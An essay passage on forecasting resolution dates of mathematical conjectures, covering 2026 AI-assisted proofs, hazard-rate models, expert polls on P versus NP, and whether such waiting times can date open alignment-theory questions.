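The Clay Institute has not decided whether to pay its prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, said the rules "were drawn up in a pre-AI era", according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), but he called the announcement historically significant. The measured wait ends in November 2026 regardless of the institute's decision.

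Nobody fully understands the proof yet. It adapts a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov, which works in a simpler setting that resembles the whole numbers. One step of that argument fails for the whole numbers themselves. Alpöge replaced it with a chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge admitted in a footnote that he was not an expert in the parts Claude had developed and that his summary of them "might make zero sense". By December no journal had published a complete account that people could read.

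A human proof may also have been on the way. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who had worked on it for almost 12 years without AI and had planned another year of revision. The draft aims to cover an even larger family of functions than Alpöge's proof does. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they found with the help of AI models. On page 522, Masullo had left himself a note to state and prove the main theorems about the zeros, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Pracował nad dowodem niemal 12 lat i planował jeszcze rok*.

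AI may have shortened a wait of 167 years by only a year or two if Masullo's approach works, but it could have shortened it by decades if the approach fails. A list of resolution dates can't show which is true, because it doesn't include when people would have solved the problem without AI.

### How often attempts succeed

The rate of resolution depends on how many problems people try and how often they succeed. The Decoder reports that early in 2026 a database of AI attempts at Erdős problems showed a success rate of 1% to 2%, mostly on easier problems. The number of problems tried is also available for several larger tests.

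| Test | Tried | Successes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, January 2026 | 700 conjectures | 4 new solutions | 0.6% |
| Google DeepMind, May 2026 | 353 formal statements | 9 statements | 2.5% |
| Epoch AI, GPT-6 Astra, fixed budget | 68 conjectures | 2 | 3% |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | about 4,000 problems | 372 families of results | 9% |

These shares don't form a trend, since the problems and the budgets differ. DeepMind's nine successes came from seven Erdős problems, because the 353 statements included parts and variants of the same problem. Adamczewski and Bloom consider only four of the seven unambiguously resolved. A fifth counts as solved under one reading of its wording, and two remain open.

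Epoch AI's test is the most controlled. Each of five models got one attempt at each of the 68 conjectures, with a $300 budget, 72 hours and no human guidance, and had to produce a proof or a refutation in Lean. GPT-6 Astra resolved two, and the other four models resolved none. The benchmark run cost roughly $20,000, or about $10,000 per resolution.

Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra more attempts and larger budgets, which raised its total to five at a cost of over $220,000. It succeeded in all six attempts at one conjecture and all four at another, but failed in all 172 completed attempts at 56 others. Results this uneven would be practically impossible if all 68 conjectures had been equally hard for Astra.

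Some conjectures that one model failed to solve did not stay open for long. By 29 October, 12 more of the 68 conjectures had solutions, including at least five of the 56 that Astra had failed to solve in two or more attempts.

OpenAI's October release is much larger but less controlled. The company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published 722 papers, grouped into 372 families of related results. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, break down the claims:

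- OpenAI presents 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved, or about 234. That is roughly 6% of the problems it tried.
- Another 27% are solutions to special cases.
- 42% have a complete Lean certificate, or about 156.

OpenAI withdrew three papers within a day because of a sign error and corrected 14 others. A company representative told Retraction Watch that about half the results had appeared without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. Three withdrawals is a small share of 722 papers, but one day was too short to find most errors in work that nobody outside the company had read.

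The true share could be higher or lower than 9%. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that OpenAI published only results it considered significant, so the model may have solved other problems too. But some of the claimed solutions will probably turn out to be wrong or incomplete. A different choice of 4,000 problems could also have given a very different share.

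Attempts that use little computing can raise the hazard rate even when most of them fail. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* equates the computing used for the average October result with three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's subscription service. No mathematician could make a serious attempt at 4,000 problems. A 6% success rate over that many problems yields more resolutions than a much higher rate over the few that one person can study.

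### A change in the date, not the age

The problems in the table of well-known cases were between about 50 and 167 years old, and all were resolved within the same seven months. During that period, researchers used AI on problems posed only months earlier, so whatever changed in 2026 affected both old and new conjectures.

A model based on age alone can't represent this. It gives each conjecture a hazard rate h(a) that depends on its age a. A better model adds a factor for the calendar year c:

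h(a, c) = h₀(a) × m(c)

Here h₀ is the rate at each age under earlier conditions, and m is how many times higher the rate is in a given year. If m jumps from 1 to 20 in 2026, the rate rises twentyfold for old and new conjectures alike. In reality the factor also depends on the field, since language models have done better in number theory and combinatorics than in some other areas.

An invented example shows how badly the simpler model can fail. Mathematicians pose ten conjectures a year from 1926 to 2025 and resolve them at a constant rate of 0.01. By the end of 2025 they have resolved about 368 of the 1,000, over 36,800 years of exposure. In 2026 the hazard rate jumps to 0.25, which adds about 140 resolutions and only 560 years of exposure. Fitting a single rate to all the data gives

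(368 + 140)/(36,800 + 560) = 0.0136

The fitted rate implies that 1.4% of the open conjectures will be resolved in 2027. If the new conditions last, the true figure is 22%. The fitted rate is much lower because it combines a century of data from before the conditions changed with only one year of data since.

Plotting the survival curve wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the 140 new resolutions are spread over every age up to 100 and lower the curve a little everywhere, with no sudden break. A jump in 2026 also violates the Kaplan–Meier estimator's assumption that conjectures from different eras have the same chance of being resolved at a given age. Laplace's rule of succession doesn't account for the jump either. It gave the Riemann hypothesis a 0.6% chance of being resolved in 2026, based only on the 166 years it had gone unresolved.

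Calculating a separate rate for each calendar year solves this problem. In the example, the rate is 0.01 for every year up to 2025 and 0.25 for 2026. The two rates for the Erdős database are a rough version of this calculation.

We can't predict the next value of m from one unusual year. Half the open problems would be resolved in under three years if the rate stayed at 0.25, but that would take 69 years if it fell back to 0.01. The actual rate will depend on how many of the remaining problems the models can solve and how much computing AI companies choose to devote to them.

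### What the sceptics dispute

Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, as saying that people should treat OpenAI's claims about solving problems with a single agent as unverified until others can use the model and repeat the results. OpenAI had not released the model, and it published prompts for only ten of the proofs. Sutherland's objection applies to how the model found its results and what they cost. It doesn't affect a proof with a valid Lean certificate, which is correct however it was found, as long as the formal statement matches the original problem. By 10 October nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched for the release as a whole.

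Epoch AI's test answers part of the objection, since outsiders ran a pre-release model under published conditions and checked every proof. But a high rate of resolution that depends on private models could end if a company lost interest. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, OpenAI spent millions of dollars on computing for the Millennium Problems only after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one.

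The October results don't support another complaint, that AI mostly finds counterexamples, which require less understanding than proofs. Only 21% of those results were counterexamples, whereas 29% of the Erdős problems listed as either proved or disproved were disproved. The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery* reports the mathematician Andrew Blumberg's view that the Jacobian counterexample "tells us essentially nothing", because checking a great many polynomials is hard for people and easy for machines. He may be right about that case, but a counterexample ends the wait for a resolution just as a proof does.

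Selective reporting is a more serious problem. Adamczewski and Bloom quote Terence Tao as saying in a 2026 lecture that "successes are announced and failures are not". When OpenAI announced ten results in August, Willison (2026) pointed out that it hadn't said how many other problems it had tried and failed to solve. Missing failures make a success rate per attempt meaningless. They affect a hazard rate much less, because it is calculated over every open problem on a list, whether or not anyone tried to solve it. The figure of 17 solutions out of 68 doesn't depend on how many attempts went unreported.

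Announcements can still give AI too much credit. OpenAI first said that nobody had made progress on the main results of its August problems for at least a decade. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them, and the company changed its wording. If mathematicians had recently brought a problem close to a solution, its hazard rate had risen before the model solved it.

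AI may also replace some human work. Noga Alon of Princeton University has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, but he has stopped trying because he sees no point now that AI can solve them. The net effect of AI on the hazard rate is the solutions it adds minus those that people like Alon would have found. The loss of human solutions is probably small so far, since people were solving few of these problems each year, but it could grow if students stop learning to work on them.

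The strongest reason to expect a slowdown is that AI may be using up a backlog of neglected problems. Adamczewski and Bloom write that many of the Erdős problems AI solved were obscure and needed only small changes to known methods. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, even the most impressive AI results as of July 2026 applied known techniques. Sutherland suspects that a reputation for difficulty keeps people away from some problems that have easy solutions. A backlog of such problems would produce a burst of resolutions and then run out.

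The Riemann hypothesis doesn't fit this explanation well, since it was never neglected. Mathematicians had looked for a proof for 167 years and widely expected one to need new ideas. Once people can explain the proof, it will become clearer whether Claude supplied such ideas or found an overlooked combination of old ones.

Proof checking is changing even faster than problem solving. In September 2025, fewer than 1% of the resolved Erdős problems had a solution formalized in Lean. By October 2026, 54% did. Bloom complains of 100 to 200 page papers that AI wrote and checked and that no human has read or will read. Without a formal proof, such a paper may leave it unclear whether the problem is resolved.

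## How well have forecasts of resolution dates done?

Two of the studies described earlier forecast when somebody would settle P versus NP. Arbesman and Courtland put the chance of a solution by 2024 at roughly 50%, and Hisano and Sornette at 41%. The problem was still open on 25 November 2026, when the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he felt for the first time that a proof was not far away.

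### The 41% was a forecast for a new problem

Hisano and Sornette write that they combined their rate of 0.01 a year with the growth in the number of mathematicians. But their answer is exactly what the rate gives without any growth. Stephen Cook posed P versus NP in 1971, 53 years before 2024, and

1 − exp(−0.01 × 53) = 0.41

This is the chance that mathematicians resolve a conjecture within 53 years of its posing. By January 2012, when Hisano and Sornette finished collecting their data, P versus NP had already been open for 41 of those years. In the exponential model a problem's age makes no difference, so only the 12 years still to come should count:

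1 − exp(−0.01 × 12) = 0.11

Growth in the number of mathematicians would raise this figure, and how much depends on the year in which the rate is assumed to be 0.01. None of the versions below that start from a problem still open in 2012 gives a figure close to 41%.

| Calculation | Chance of a solution by 2024 |
|---|---|
| New problem in 1971, constant rate of 0.01 | 41% |
| Open in 2012, constant rate of 0.01 | 11% |
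| Open in 2012, rate of 0.01 in 2012 and rising 2% a year | 13% |
| Open in 2012, rate of 0.01 in 1971 and rising 2% a year | 27% |
| Open in 2012, Laplace's rule of succession | 22% |

Hisano and Sornette called the earlier 50% estimate "rather optimistic", but their own estimate of 41% was also optimistic. A 41% chance of solving an open problem within 12 years requires a hazard rate of 0.044 per year, more than four times the rate they fitted.

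Arbesman and Courtland may have made the same mistake. If they used the share of their 18 problems that were solved within 53 years, that share also applies to new problems. An exponential curve that reaches 50% at 53 years gives only 17% for the 14 years after their article.

Lipton used Gott's argument to forecast when P versus NP will be solved, based only on the problem's age. He dated the problem to 1956, when Kurt Gödel described it in a letter to John von Neumann, so it was 63 years old in 2019. The argument gives a 50% chance of a solution between 2040 and 2208, and a 25% chance of one before 2040.

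Lipton's co-author, Kenneth Regan, applied Gott's argument to his own experience. He first heard of P versus NP in 1979, eight years after Cook posed it. If that was a random moment in the problem's history, he should have been 75% confident of a solution by 2003. Lipton heard of the problem within months of its appearance, so even the date by which he should have been 99.9% confident of a solution has passed without one. But Lipton was hardly a random observer, because people who work in a field hear of its problems early. For them, Gott's argument gives dates that are much too soon.

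The lack of a solution by 2024 is only weak evidence against any of these probabilities. A forecaster who gives a 41% chance of a solution expects none 59% of the time, and one who gives 11% expects none 89% of the time. The ratio of the two is 1.5, so anyone who found both forecasts equally believable beforehand should now favour the lower one by only three to two. Ten independent problems of the same kind, all still unsolved in 2024, would be much stronger evidence, because the chance of that is 0.5% under the higher forecast and 31% under the lower one. A better reason to reject the 41% forecast is the arithmetic, which anyone could have checked in 2012.

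### Sempere's 206 conjectures

A test that covers many conjectures at once avoids this difficulty. To test Laplace's rule this way, Sempere took 206 open conjectures from Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems as of 1 November 2022. He published the dataset six days later as *Math conjectures and their probabilities of survival* (2022).

Sempere gave each conjecture the chance of being resolved that Laplace's rule assigns to its age, then simulated how many of the 206 would be resolved. The last two columns below show how many resolutions to expect at the two rates fitted to famous conjectures.

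| Check due | Laplace's rule, 90% interval | Laplace's rule, 98% interval | Expected at 0.01 a year | Expected at 0.0059 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 6–16 | 4–18 | 6 | 4 |
| November 2027 | 11–24 | 9–27 | 10 | 6 |
| November 2032 | 23–40 | 20–43 | 20 | 12 |

The middle of the first interval is 11 resolutions in three years, or about 1.8% of the conjectures per year. That is nearly twice Hisano and Sornette's rate and three times AI Impacts's.

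Sempere's page still showed no result in August 2026, nine months after the first check was due, so it is unknown whether Laplace's rule passed. The well-known resolutions of 2026 all came after November 2025, so they count towards the second check rather than the first. The Riemann hypothesis, the Jacobian conjecture and the cycle double cover conjecture are probably among the 206, given their fame. That would make three resolutions towards the 11 to 24 that the rule predicts by November 2027, though the Jacobian conjecture may not count because its two-variable version is still open.

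A careful count would also follow Sempere's instruction to drop any conjecture that turns out to have been solved before November 2022, rather than count it as a success. AI systems have found many such forgotten proofs of conjectures in the Erdős database, and counting them as new would make Laplace's rule look more accurate than it is.

Even a published three-year count might not have distinguished a constant rate of 0.01 from Laplace's rule. At that constant rate, the count would fall between 2 and 10 resolutions nine times out of ten, and a count between 6 and 10 would also have fitted Laplace's rule.

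The intervals are also too narrow, because the simulation treats the conjectures as independent. The monthly counts in the Erdős database vary about six times as much as they would if problems were resolved independently. With that much bunching, the 90% interval for three years would run from 0 to about 24 instead of from 6 to 16, and almost no plausible count would fall outside it.

If Laplace's rule failed, Sempere planned to find the number of pseudo-counts that would have made it correct after three years, then see whether the corrected rule predicted the counts after five and ten. This plan has probably been spoiled because AI's abilities jumped between the first check and the second. A correction fitted to the November 2025 count is likely to predict too few resolutions by November 2027, even if it describes the effect of a conjecture's age perfectly.

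### Hilbert's three problems

According to an often-repeated story, David Hilbert predicted in a lecture around 1920 when three open problems would be solved. He expected to live to see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He thought the youngest people in the room might see Fermat's Last Theorem proved, but that nobody there would see a proof that 2^√2 is transcendental, meaning it is not a solution of any polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. The story seems to come from a listener's memory rather than anything Hilbert published, so its wording and date are uncertain.

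Mathematicians solved the three problems in the opposite order. Rodion Kuzmin proved that 2^√2 is transcendental in 1930, while Hilbert was still alive. Wiles and Taylor completed the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1994. The Riemann hypothesis remained unsolved until 2026.

There are only six ways to order three problems, so a random ranking would be exactly backwards one time in six. Hilbert's ranking is memorable mainly because he was so eminent, but it does show how a new method can overturn a ranking. In 1920 there was no sign of a method for proving 2^√2 transcendental, and without one the problem looked hopeless. In 1929 Alexander Gelfond found a way to prove that certain powers are transcendental, and Kuzmin extended it to 2^√2 within a year.

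Forecasting is much easier for someone who can already see the method of proof. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2022), the number theorist Larry Washington was asked about Fermat's Last Theorem after a 1989 episode of *Star Trek* mentioned it. He said that somebody would solve it within ten years, and he was right. Ribet had linked the theorem to the conjecture about elliptic curves in 1986, and Washington would have known about this. But this is only one success, and people tend to forget the number theorists who guessed wrong.

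### What computer scientists predicted for P versus NP

The best record of expert forecasts comes from William Gasarch, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, who has polled his colleagues several times about P versus NP. *The P=?NP Poll* (Gasarch, 2002) reports replies from 100 people, 79 of whom estimated when the problem would be resolved. Seventeen chose a date before 2020, and all 17 were wrong. Juris Hartmanis, a founder of computational complexity theory, guessed 2012, László Lovász and Neil Immerman both guessed 2017, and Donald Knuth guessed "either 2048 or 4096".

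As a group, the respondents did better than those 17. Treating the spread of their answers as a probability distribution gives a 22% chance of a resolution before 2020. A constant rate of 0.01 would have given 16%, and Laplace's rule 36%. No resolution came before 2020, an outcome with a 78% chance on the group's answers, so the result doesn't count against the group's forecast.

Stephan Fenner thought that nobody would ever resolve the question. Instead of naming a date, he said he would bet $5,000 that it would stay open for 5 years, $1,000 for 10 years, $500 for 20 and $200 for 40. He would have won the first three bets, and the last runs until 2042. The stakes are more informative than a single year because they show how his confidence fell as the period grew.

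Gasarch's second poll, with 152 respondents, appeared ten years later in Hemaspaandra's *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 74*. By then the experts had become more pessimistic.

| | 2002 poll | 2012 poll |
|---|---|---|
| Expected a resolution before 2020 | 17 | 2 |
| Expected a resolution before 2030 | 30 | 19 |
| Expected a resolution before 2100 | 62 | 81 |
| Expected it later than 2100 or never | 17 | 63 |
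| Did not know or gave no date | 21 | 8 |

Among those who gave an answer, the share expecting a resolution before 2030 fell from 38% to 13%, and the share expecting one before 2100 fell from 78% to 56%. (The article gives the share of 2012 respondents who chose a date after 2100 as 63%, but 63 is the number of people, and the share is 41%.) Some of the fall may come from a change in who replied, since only 28 people took part in both polls. A reasonable forecaster would also predict a later date after ten more years without a solution.

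Paul Beame wrote that the question was 40 years old, so he would bet even money on a resolution in the next 40. This is almost the same reasoning as Laplace's rule. He also remembered a 1986 magazine article in which two leading researchers expected an answer by 2000, and one said a proof within three years would not surprise him. In the first poll, Jeff Hirst recalled telling a colleague in the mid-1980s that somebody would solve the problem by 1990 "for sure".

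Several respondents thought the question had no useful answer. Eric Allender predicted a proof within 25 years but called his estimate completely meaningless. Aaronson cited the physicist David Deutsch, who argues that nobody can give even a probability for an event that depends on knowledge not yet created. Aaronson said he was unsure even of the logarithm of the number of years, so decades, centuries and millennia all seemed possible to him.

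Deutsch's argument goes too far in implying that forecasts for conjectures are worthless. Nobody can predict the content of a proof without having it, but mathematicians produce proofs often enough for the frequency to be measured, just as an insurer can estimate the number of house fires without knowing which houses will burn. The argument is stronger for a single problem such as P versus NP, because its resolution date depends on one particular idea, for which there is no frequency to measure.

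The polls also asked how somebody would solve the problem. In 2002 one respondent expected a computer-assisted proof, and Immerman thought that computer-generated lemmas would help. In 2012, 77 people named a technique: 65 expected new techniques and hard mathematics, two expected a computer-assisted proof, and a proof inspired by machine learning came up once or twice. People who guessed a date in the 2020s may still be right, but the solution would probably not come about in the way they expected.

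### Forecasts for the Riemann hypothesis

In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Zvi quotes Terence Tao as saying that the problem needs "something beyond current AI… maybe 2050". Zvi places the remark 35 days before the proof was announced, which would be 16 October 2026. Understanding AI describes the remark as speculation about an AI-assisted proof. Both reports are second-hand and neither gives a full sentence, so it isn't clear whether Tao meant 2050 as a best guess or as an example of a distant date.

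He had given his reason in an interview that March. Mathematicians value the Riemann hypothesis, he said, partly because they are fairly sure a proof needs either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas.

Traders and amateur forecasters also expected a long wait. According to Zvi, the combined forecast of users on the website Metaculus for when the Riemann hypothesis would be resolved moved from the 2040s in July 2026 to about 2035 just before the announcement. He adds that many users rarely update their forecasts, so in November they probably expected a date somewhat earlier than 2035.

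Manifold is a site where people bet with play money. In February 2026, traders in a very small Manifold market, *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?*, put the chance of no proof at 75%. They gave 3% to AI alone, 1.7% to people alone and 20% to a collaboration between people and AI, which is how the proof came about. In June, a larger Manifold market gave a 42% chance that an AI program would resolve the hypothesis before 2035, according to the aggregator Coinrithm.

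Each of these forecasts can be turned into a yearly rate if the hazard is constant and each date is a median.

| Forecast | Made in | Implied rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| Rate fitted to famous conjectures | 2012 | 0.01 |
| Tao, about 2050 | October 2026 | 0.03 |
| Metaculus, 2040s | July 2026 | 0.03–0.05 |
| Manifold, 42% before 2035 | June 2026 | 0.06 |
| Metaculus, about 2035 | November 2026 | 0.08 |
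| Manifold, 25% by 2028 | February 2026 | 0.10–0.15 |

All of these forecasters expected a proof sooner than the historical record would suggest, by a factor of at least three. They had allowed for AI but underestimated its effect. A rate of 0.08 per year gives less than a 1% chance of a proof in any month.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters, people with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments, about the Millennium Problems. According to Understanding AI, they gave a 10% chance that somebody would solve another one by the end of 2026. With six problems open, an annual rate of 0.01 for each would give about 6% for a full year, so their forecast was also above the historical rate. Events with a 10% chance happen one time in ten, so this one is little evidence about their judgement unless they made similar mistakes on other questions about mathematics.

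Claude did worse than any of them. Someone asked it for the chance of a proof within 40 days, and it answered 0.05%, adding that any figure above 0.5% would be badly miscalibrated. That was about half the 0.11% implied by the historical rate of 0.01 a year, which comes from a century of mathematics without AI. Claude later decided that its biggest mistake had been to overlook that people are more likely to ask such a question when a proof may already exist.

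Two correct forecasts also deserve some caution. In December 2024 Matt Schwartz bet the mathematician Daniel Litt, at even odds, that a proof would appear by the end of 2026. Schwartz won $200, but at the prices of the time Litt had much the better side of the bet. In July 2026 a writer called Myk posted a story in which the Riemann hypothesis is resolved on 21 November 2026, the day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof. In the same story somebody overturns Gödel's theorems the following February, which is impossible because they are proved. There are thousands of posts about AI, so a few will name the right day by chance.

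### What exactly the questions asked

A forecast can also miss because of how the question is worded. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) requires an AI to solve a Millennium Problem without human help and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. The Riemann proof meets neither condition, since Alpöge worked on it with Claude and no journal has published it. Manifold's question about 2028 also requires publication in a prestigious journal. These questions may stay open for years even though the proof has been found.

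The Metaculus forecasts for this question did not move earlier as AI improved. The median was December 2033 in January 2025, July 2036 six months later and December 2035 in June 2026, while the chance of a solution before 2030 fell from 39% to 27%. At most 17 people had forecast, so one or two newcomers could have shifted the median by years. Short-term questions were easier to forecast. In January 2025, 75 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems* gave a 0.8% chance of this happening before July 2025, and it did not happen. The price in Manifold's *OpenAI discovers the first proof of the Riemann Hypothesis before 2027?* was 3% in April 2026, which also looks sensible now that the first proof has come from someone working with Anthropic's model.

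After the Riemann proof, prices for P versus NP jumped. In May 2026, traders in Manifold's *Will AI resolve P vs NP by 2050?* had given a 45% chance. Zvi reports that the price of a resolution before 2028 in a real-money market rose from 5% to more than 50% within about a week. The same market's price for a resolution in the 37 days left in 2026 was 16%, which he considers too high. Those two prices imply a hazard rate of about 1.7 a year until the end of December and about 0.5 a year during 2027. That drop makes sense only if traders believed somebody already had a proof and was about to release it.

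### Wrong about the difficulty, or wrong about the method?

A forecaster can misjudge how hard a problem is compared with others, or how quickly mathematicians will get better tools. The order in which problems are solved helps to tell these errors apart. If a forecaster is wrong only about the tools, the problems should be solved in roughly the expected order, but earlier or later than expected.

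Something similar happened with a simpler relative of P versus NP. In 1979, Leslie Valiant conjectured that no small circuit of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent, a close relative of the determinant. Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that complexity theorists have long regarded this conjecture, written VP ≠ VNP, as a warm-up for P versus NP. Anthropic and OpenAI both released proofs of it on 23 November 2026. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* notes that Anthropic's paper does not settle P versus NP. Experts had expected the easier problem to be resolved first, but the date surprised them.

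Gasarch made the same kind of error with the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find approximate solutions to certain puzzles. He scores his own forecasts in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (Gasarch, 2026). In 2006 he expected a proof by 2011, which was wrong. In 2016 he expected one by 2026, which was right. In January 2026 he expected one by 2046, and the proof came within months. He calls himself "right literally but wrong really" on that last forecast because he had been thinking of 10 to 20 years. A forecast of "by 2046" counts as correct however early the proof comes, so a fair score has to consider the whole range of dates the forecaster had in mind.

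In the 2012 poll, Beame thought that within a decade somebody would find an algorithm that beat the limits in the Unique Games conjecture, so he was wrong about the answer as well as the date.

Matrix multiplication is harder to classify. On 24 November OpenAI claimed to have found the exact rate at which the work of multiplying two large matrices must grow with their size. Many of Aaronson's colleagues had been extremely confident of a lower rate. Aaronson had been agnostic about the rate, but had never expected proving any such limit to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP. Perhaps he overestimated the difficulty of the matrix problem, in which case its solution gives little evidence about how soon P versus NP will be resolved. Or perhaps the two problems are about equally hard and the tools have improved enormously, in which case P versus NP could be resolved soon. His new optimism fits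 the second explanation. Hilbert's example is a reason to doubt it, because two problems can look equally hopeless until someone finds a method that works for only one.

Gasarch describes a clearer misjudgement in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were* (2026). Erdős and Paul Turán conjectured that any set of positive whole numbers whose reciprocals add up to infinity contains evenly spaced sequences of every length. Thomas Bloom and Olof Sisask proved this for sequences of three numbers in 2020. Gasarch expected mathematicians to extend the known method one step at a time. He thought they might prove it for four numbers, but that anything longer was out of reach. OpenAI's model proved it for all lengths at once.

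Gasarch made a similar assumption about the problem of how many colours are needed to colour the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour. In 2018 Aubrey de Grey used a network of 1,581 points to show that four colours are not enough. OpenAI later ruled out five with a proof that any colouring with five colours could be turned into a more regular one, and that no such regular colouring exists. When Gasarch heard of the result, he supposed that OpenAI's model had searched for a bigger network. A forecast of the date based on the growth of computer searches would have tracked a method the proof did not use.

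Tao's remark about the Riemann hypothesis may be one of the errors about tools. Alpöge's extension of Stepanov's argument looks like the new connection between areas of mathematics that Tao had said was needed. If so, Tao understood what the problem required and was wrong only about how soon an AI could help find it.

At a dinner on 19 November, someone asked Aaronson whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was still several years away. He answered that nobody should be sure of such things any more, and he woke the next morning to news of the proof, as he recounts in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026).

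## Can these waiting times set dates for unsolved alignment questions?

AI alignment is the task of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Researchers would like to know whether its hardest questions will take years or decades to answer, but the field is too young to have a useful record. Mathematics has a long record of precise questions and dated answers, so some forecasters have used that record instead.

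Bergal argues that "to the extent that" open theoretical problems in AI are similar to mathematical ones, the time mathematicians take may help in forming a prior, a probability chosen before looking at the details of a case. Bergal was writing about AI theory in general and doesn't claim that the two kinds of problem are similar. For alignment, whether these waiting times can set dates depends a lot on the question.

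### How closely do alignment questions resemble conjectures?

A conjecture's waiting time starts when someone states it precisely, and many alignment questions have no precise statement. Cotton-Barratt asks how hard it is to prove or disprove the Goldbach conjecture, and how hard it is to write down a concrete description of our values. Anyone who knows what a prime number is can understand what the conjecture claims, but nobody has said what a correct description of our values would have to contain.

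Mathematicians also spend time on questions that aren't precise yet. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) set AI systems ten research questions that they had already answered. They stress that the test covers only the last and best-specified stage of research, and that most of the important work involves "figuring out what the question actually is" and developing a framework for answering it. Their example is the Poincaré conjecture, which Perelman could prove only because Thurston had found a new way of thinking about geometric objects and Richard Hamilton had invented equations for how such objects change.

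The measured wait for the Poincaré conjecture includes the decades Thurston and Hamilton needed, but not the time Poincaré and others took to arrive at the question. An alignment question without a precise statement is still in that earlier period, which none of the waiting-time studies measured.

The question can also change while people work on it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies the theory of alignment, wants to estimate how often a neural network would behave catastrophically. Running the network on random inputs and counting catastrophes doesn't work if they are extremely rare. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) therefore proposes a "matching sampling principle". The paper claims that for every type of network, there is a method that estimates the average output from the network's internal structure. Given a short explanation of that structure, the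 method should be at least as accurate as random sampling with the same running time.

ARC's first formal version of the principle had a loophole, because the "explanation" could contain the answer. The second version closes it by requiring good estimates for many randomly chosen questions about the same network. Anyone measuring how long the principle takes to resolve would have to decide whether to count from the first version or the second. Mathematical conjectures also get corrected in this way, but famous ones have usually kept the same wording for decades.

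Success in alignment is also harder to check. Lean can confirm a proof of a formal statement in hours. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023) announced a plan to align superintelligence, meaning AI systems far more capable than people. According to a footnote, the problem counts as solved only if researchers in machine learning and AI safety are persuaded that it is. Researchers can be persuaded too early, as some mathematicians were by Wiles's first proof. Reviewers found the gap in that proof within months, but an alignment method might pass every test on today's systems and fail only on a more capable one.

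The fitted rates count both proofs and refutations, but the two would have different consequences for alignment. If the question is whether a reliable way to align superintelligence exists, a proof that none does would resolve it without giving anyone a method. Among the Erdős problems listed as proved or disproved, 29% were disproved. If alignment questions got a negative answer equally often, a 3.9% chance of resolution would mean only a 2.8% chance of a usable solution. The 29% comes from combinatorics and number theory, so it only illustrates the size of the correction.

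Alignment questions have also received less effort than famous conjectures. Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations* estimates that one to ten people work full time on the kind of theory that ARC pursues. Many more people have tried to prove the best-known conjectures, over a much longer time. A question that few people have tried to answer may turn out to be easy, so ten years without an answer is weaker evidence of difficulty for an alignment question than for a famous conjecture.

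### Formal questions from alignment theory

Some alignment researchers work on mathematical questions, which are the best candidates for a comparison with conjectures. The table lists six well-known examples and is not a survey of the field.

| Question | Posed | Precise statement? | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty: what probabilities should a reasoner give to unproved mathematical statements? | 1967 or 2014 | since 2016, for one version | logical induction (2016) answers that version, but is far too slow to use |
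| Löbian obstacle: can a system that relies on proofs trust a successor with the same axioms? | 2013 | in part | partial workarounds |
| Eliciting latent knowledge: how can people get a model to report what it "knows"? | 2021 | no | open |
| Mechanistic anomaly detection: can people tell when a model gives a good output for the wrong reason? | 2022 | no | open |
| Computational no-coincidence conjecture | 2025 | yes | open |
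| Matching sampling principle | 2025 | almost | open, with progress on special cases |

Logical uncertainty is the only one of the six with a widely recognized solution. Probability theory normally assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of what it believes, so it gives no guidance about, say, the trillionth digit of π. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues treated probabilities as prices in a market for mathematical statements. They required that no efficient trading strategy with limited losses could make unlimited profits, and found an algorithm that meets this requirement.

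The wait for this result could be 49 years, two years or zero, depending on the starting date. The philosopher Ian Hacking discussed the problem in 1967, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Garrabrant worked, put it on its research agenda in 2014. But the 2016 paper introduced both the requirement and the algorithm that meets it. There was no precise statement to prove before then, so the wait was zero by the definition used for conjectures. Much of the achievement was finding the right requirement, as one would expect from *First Proof*.

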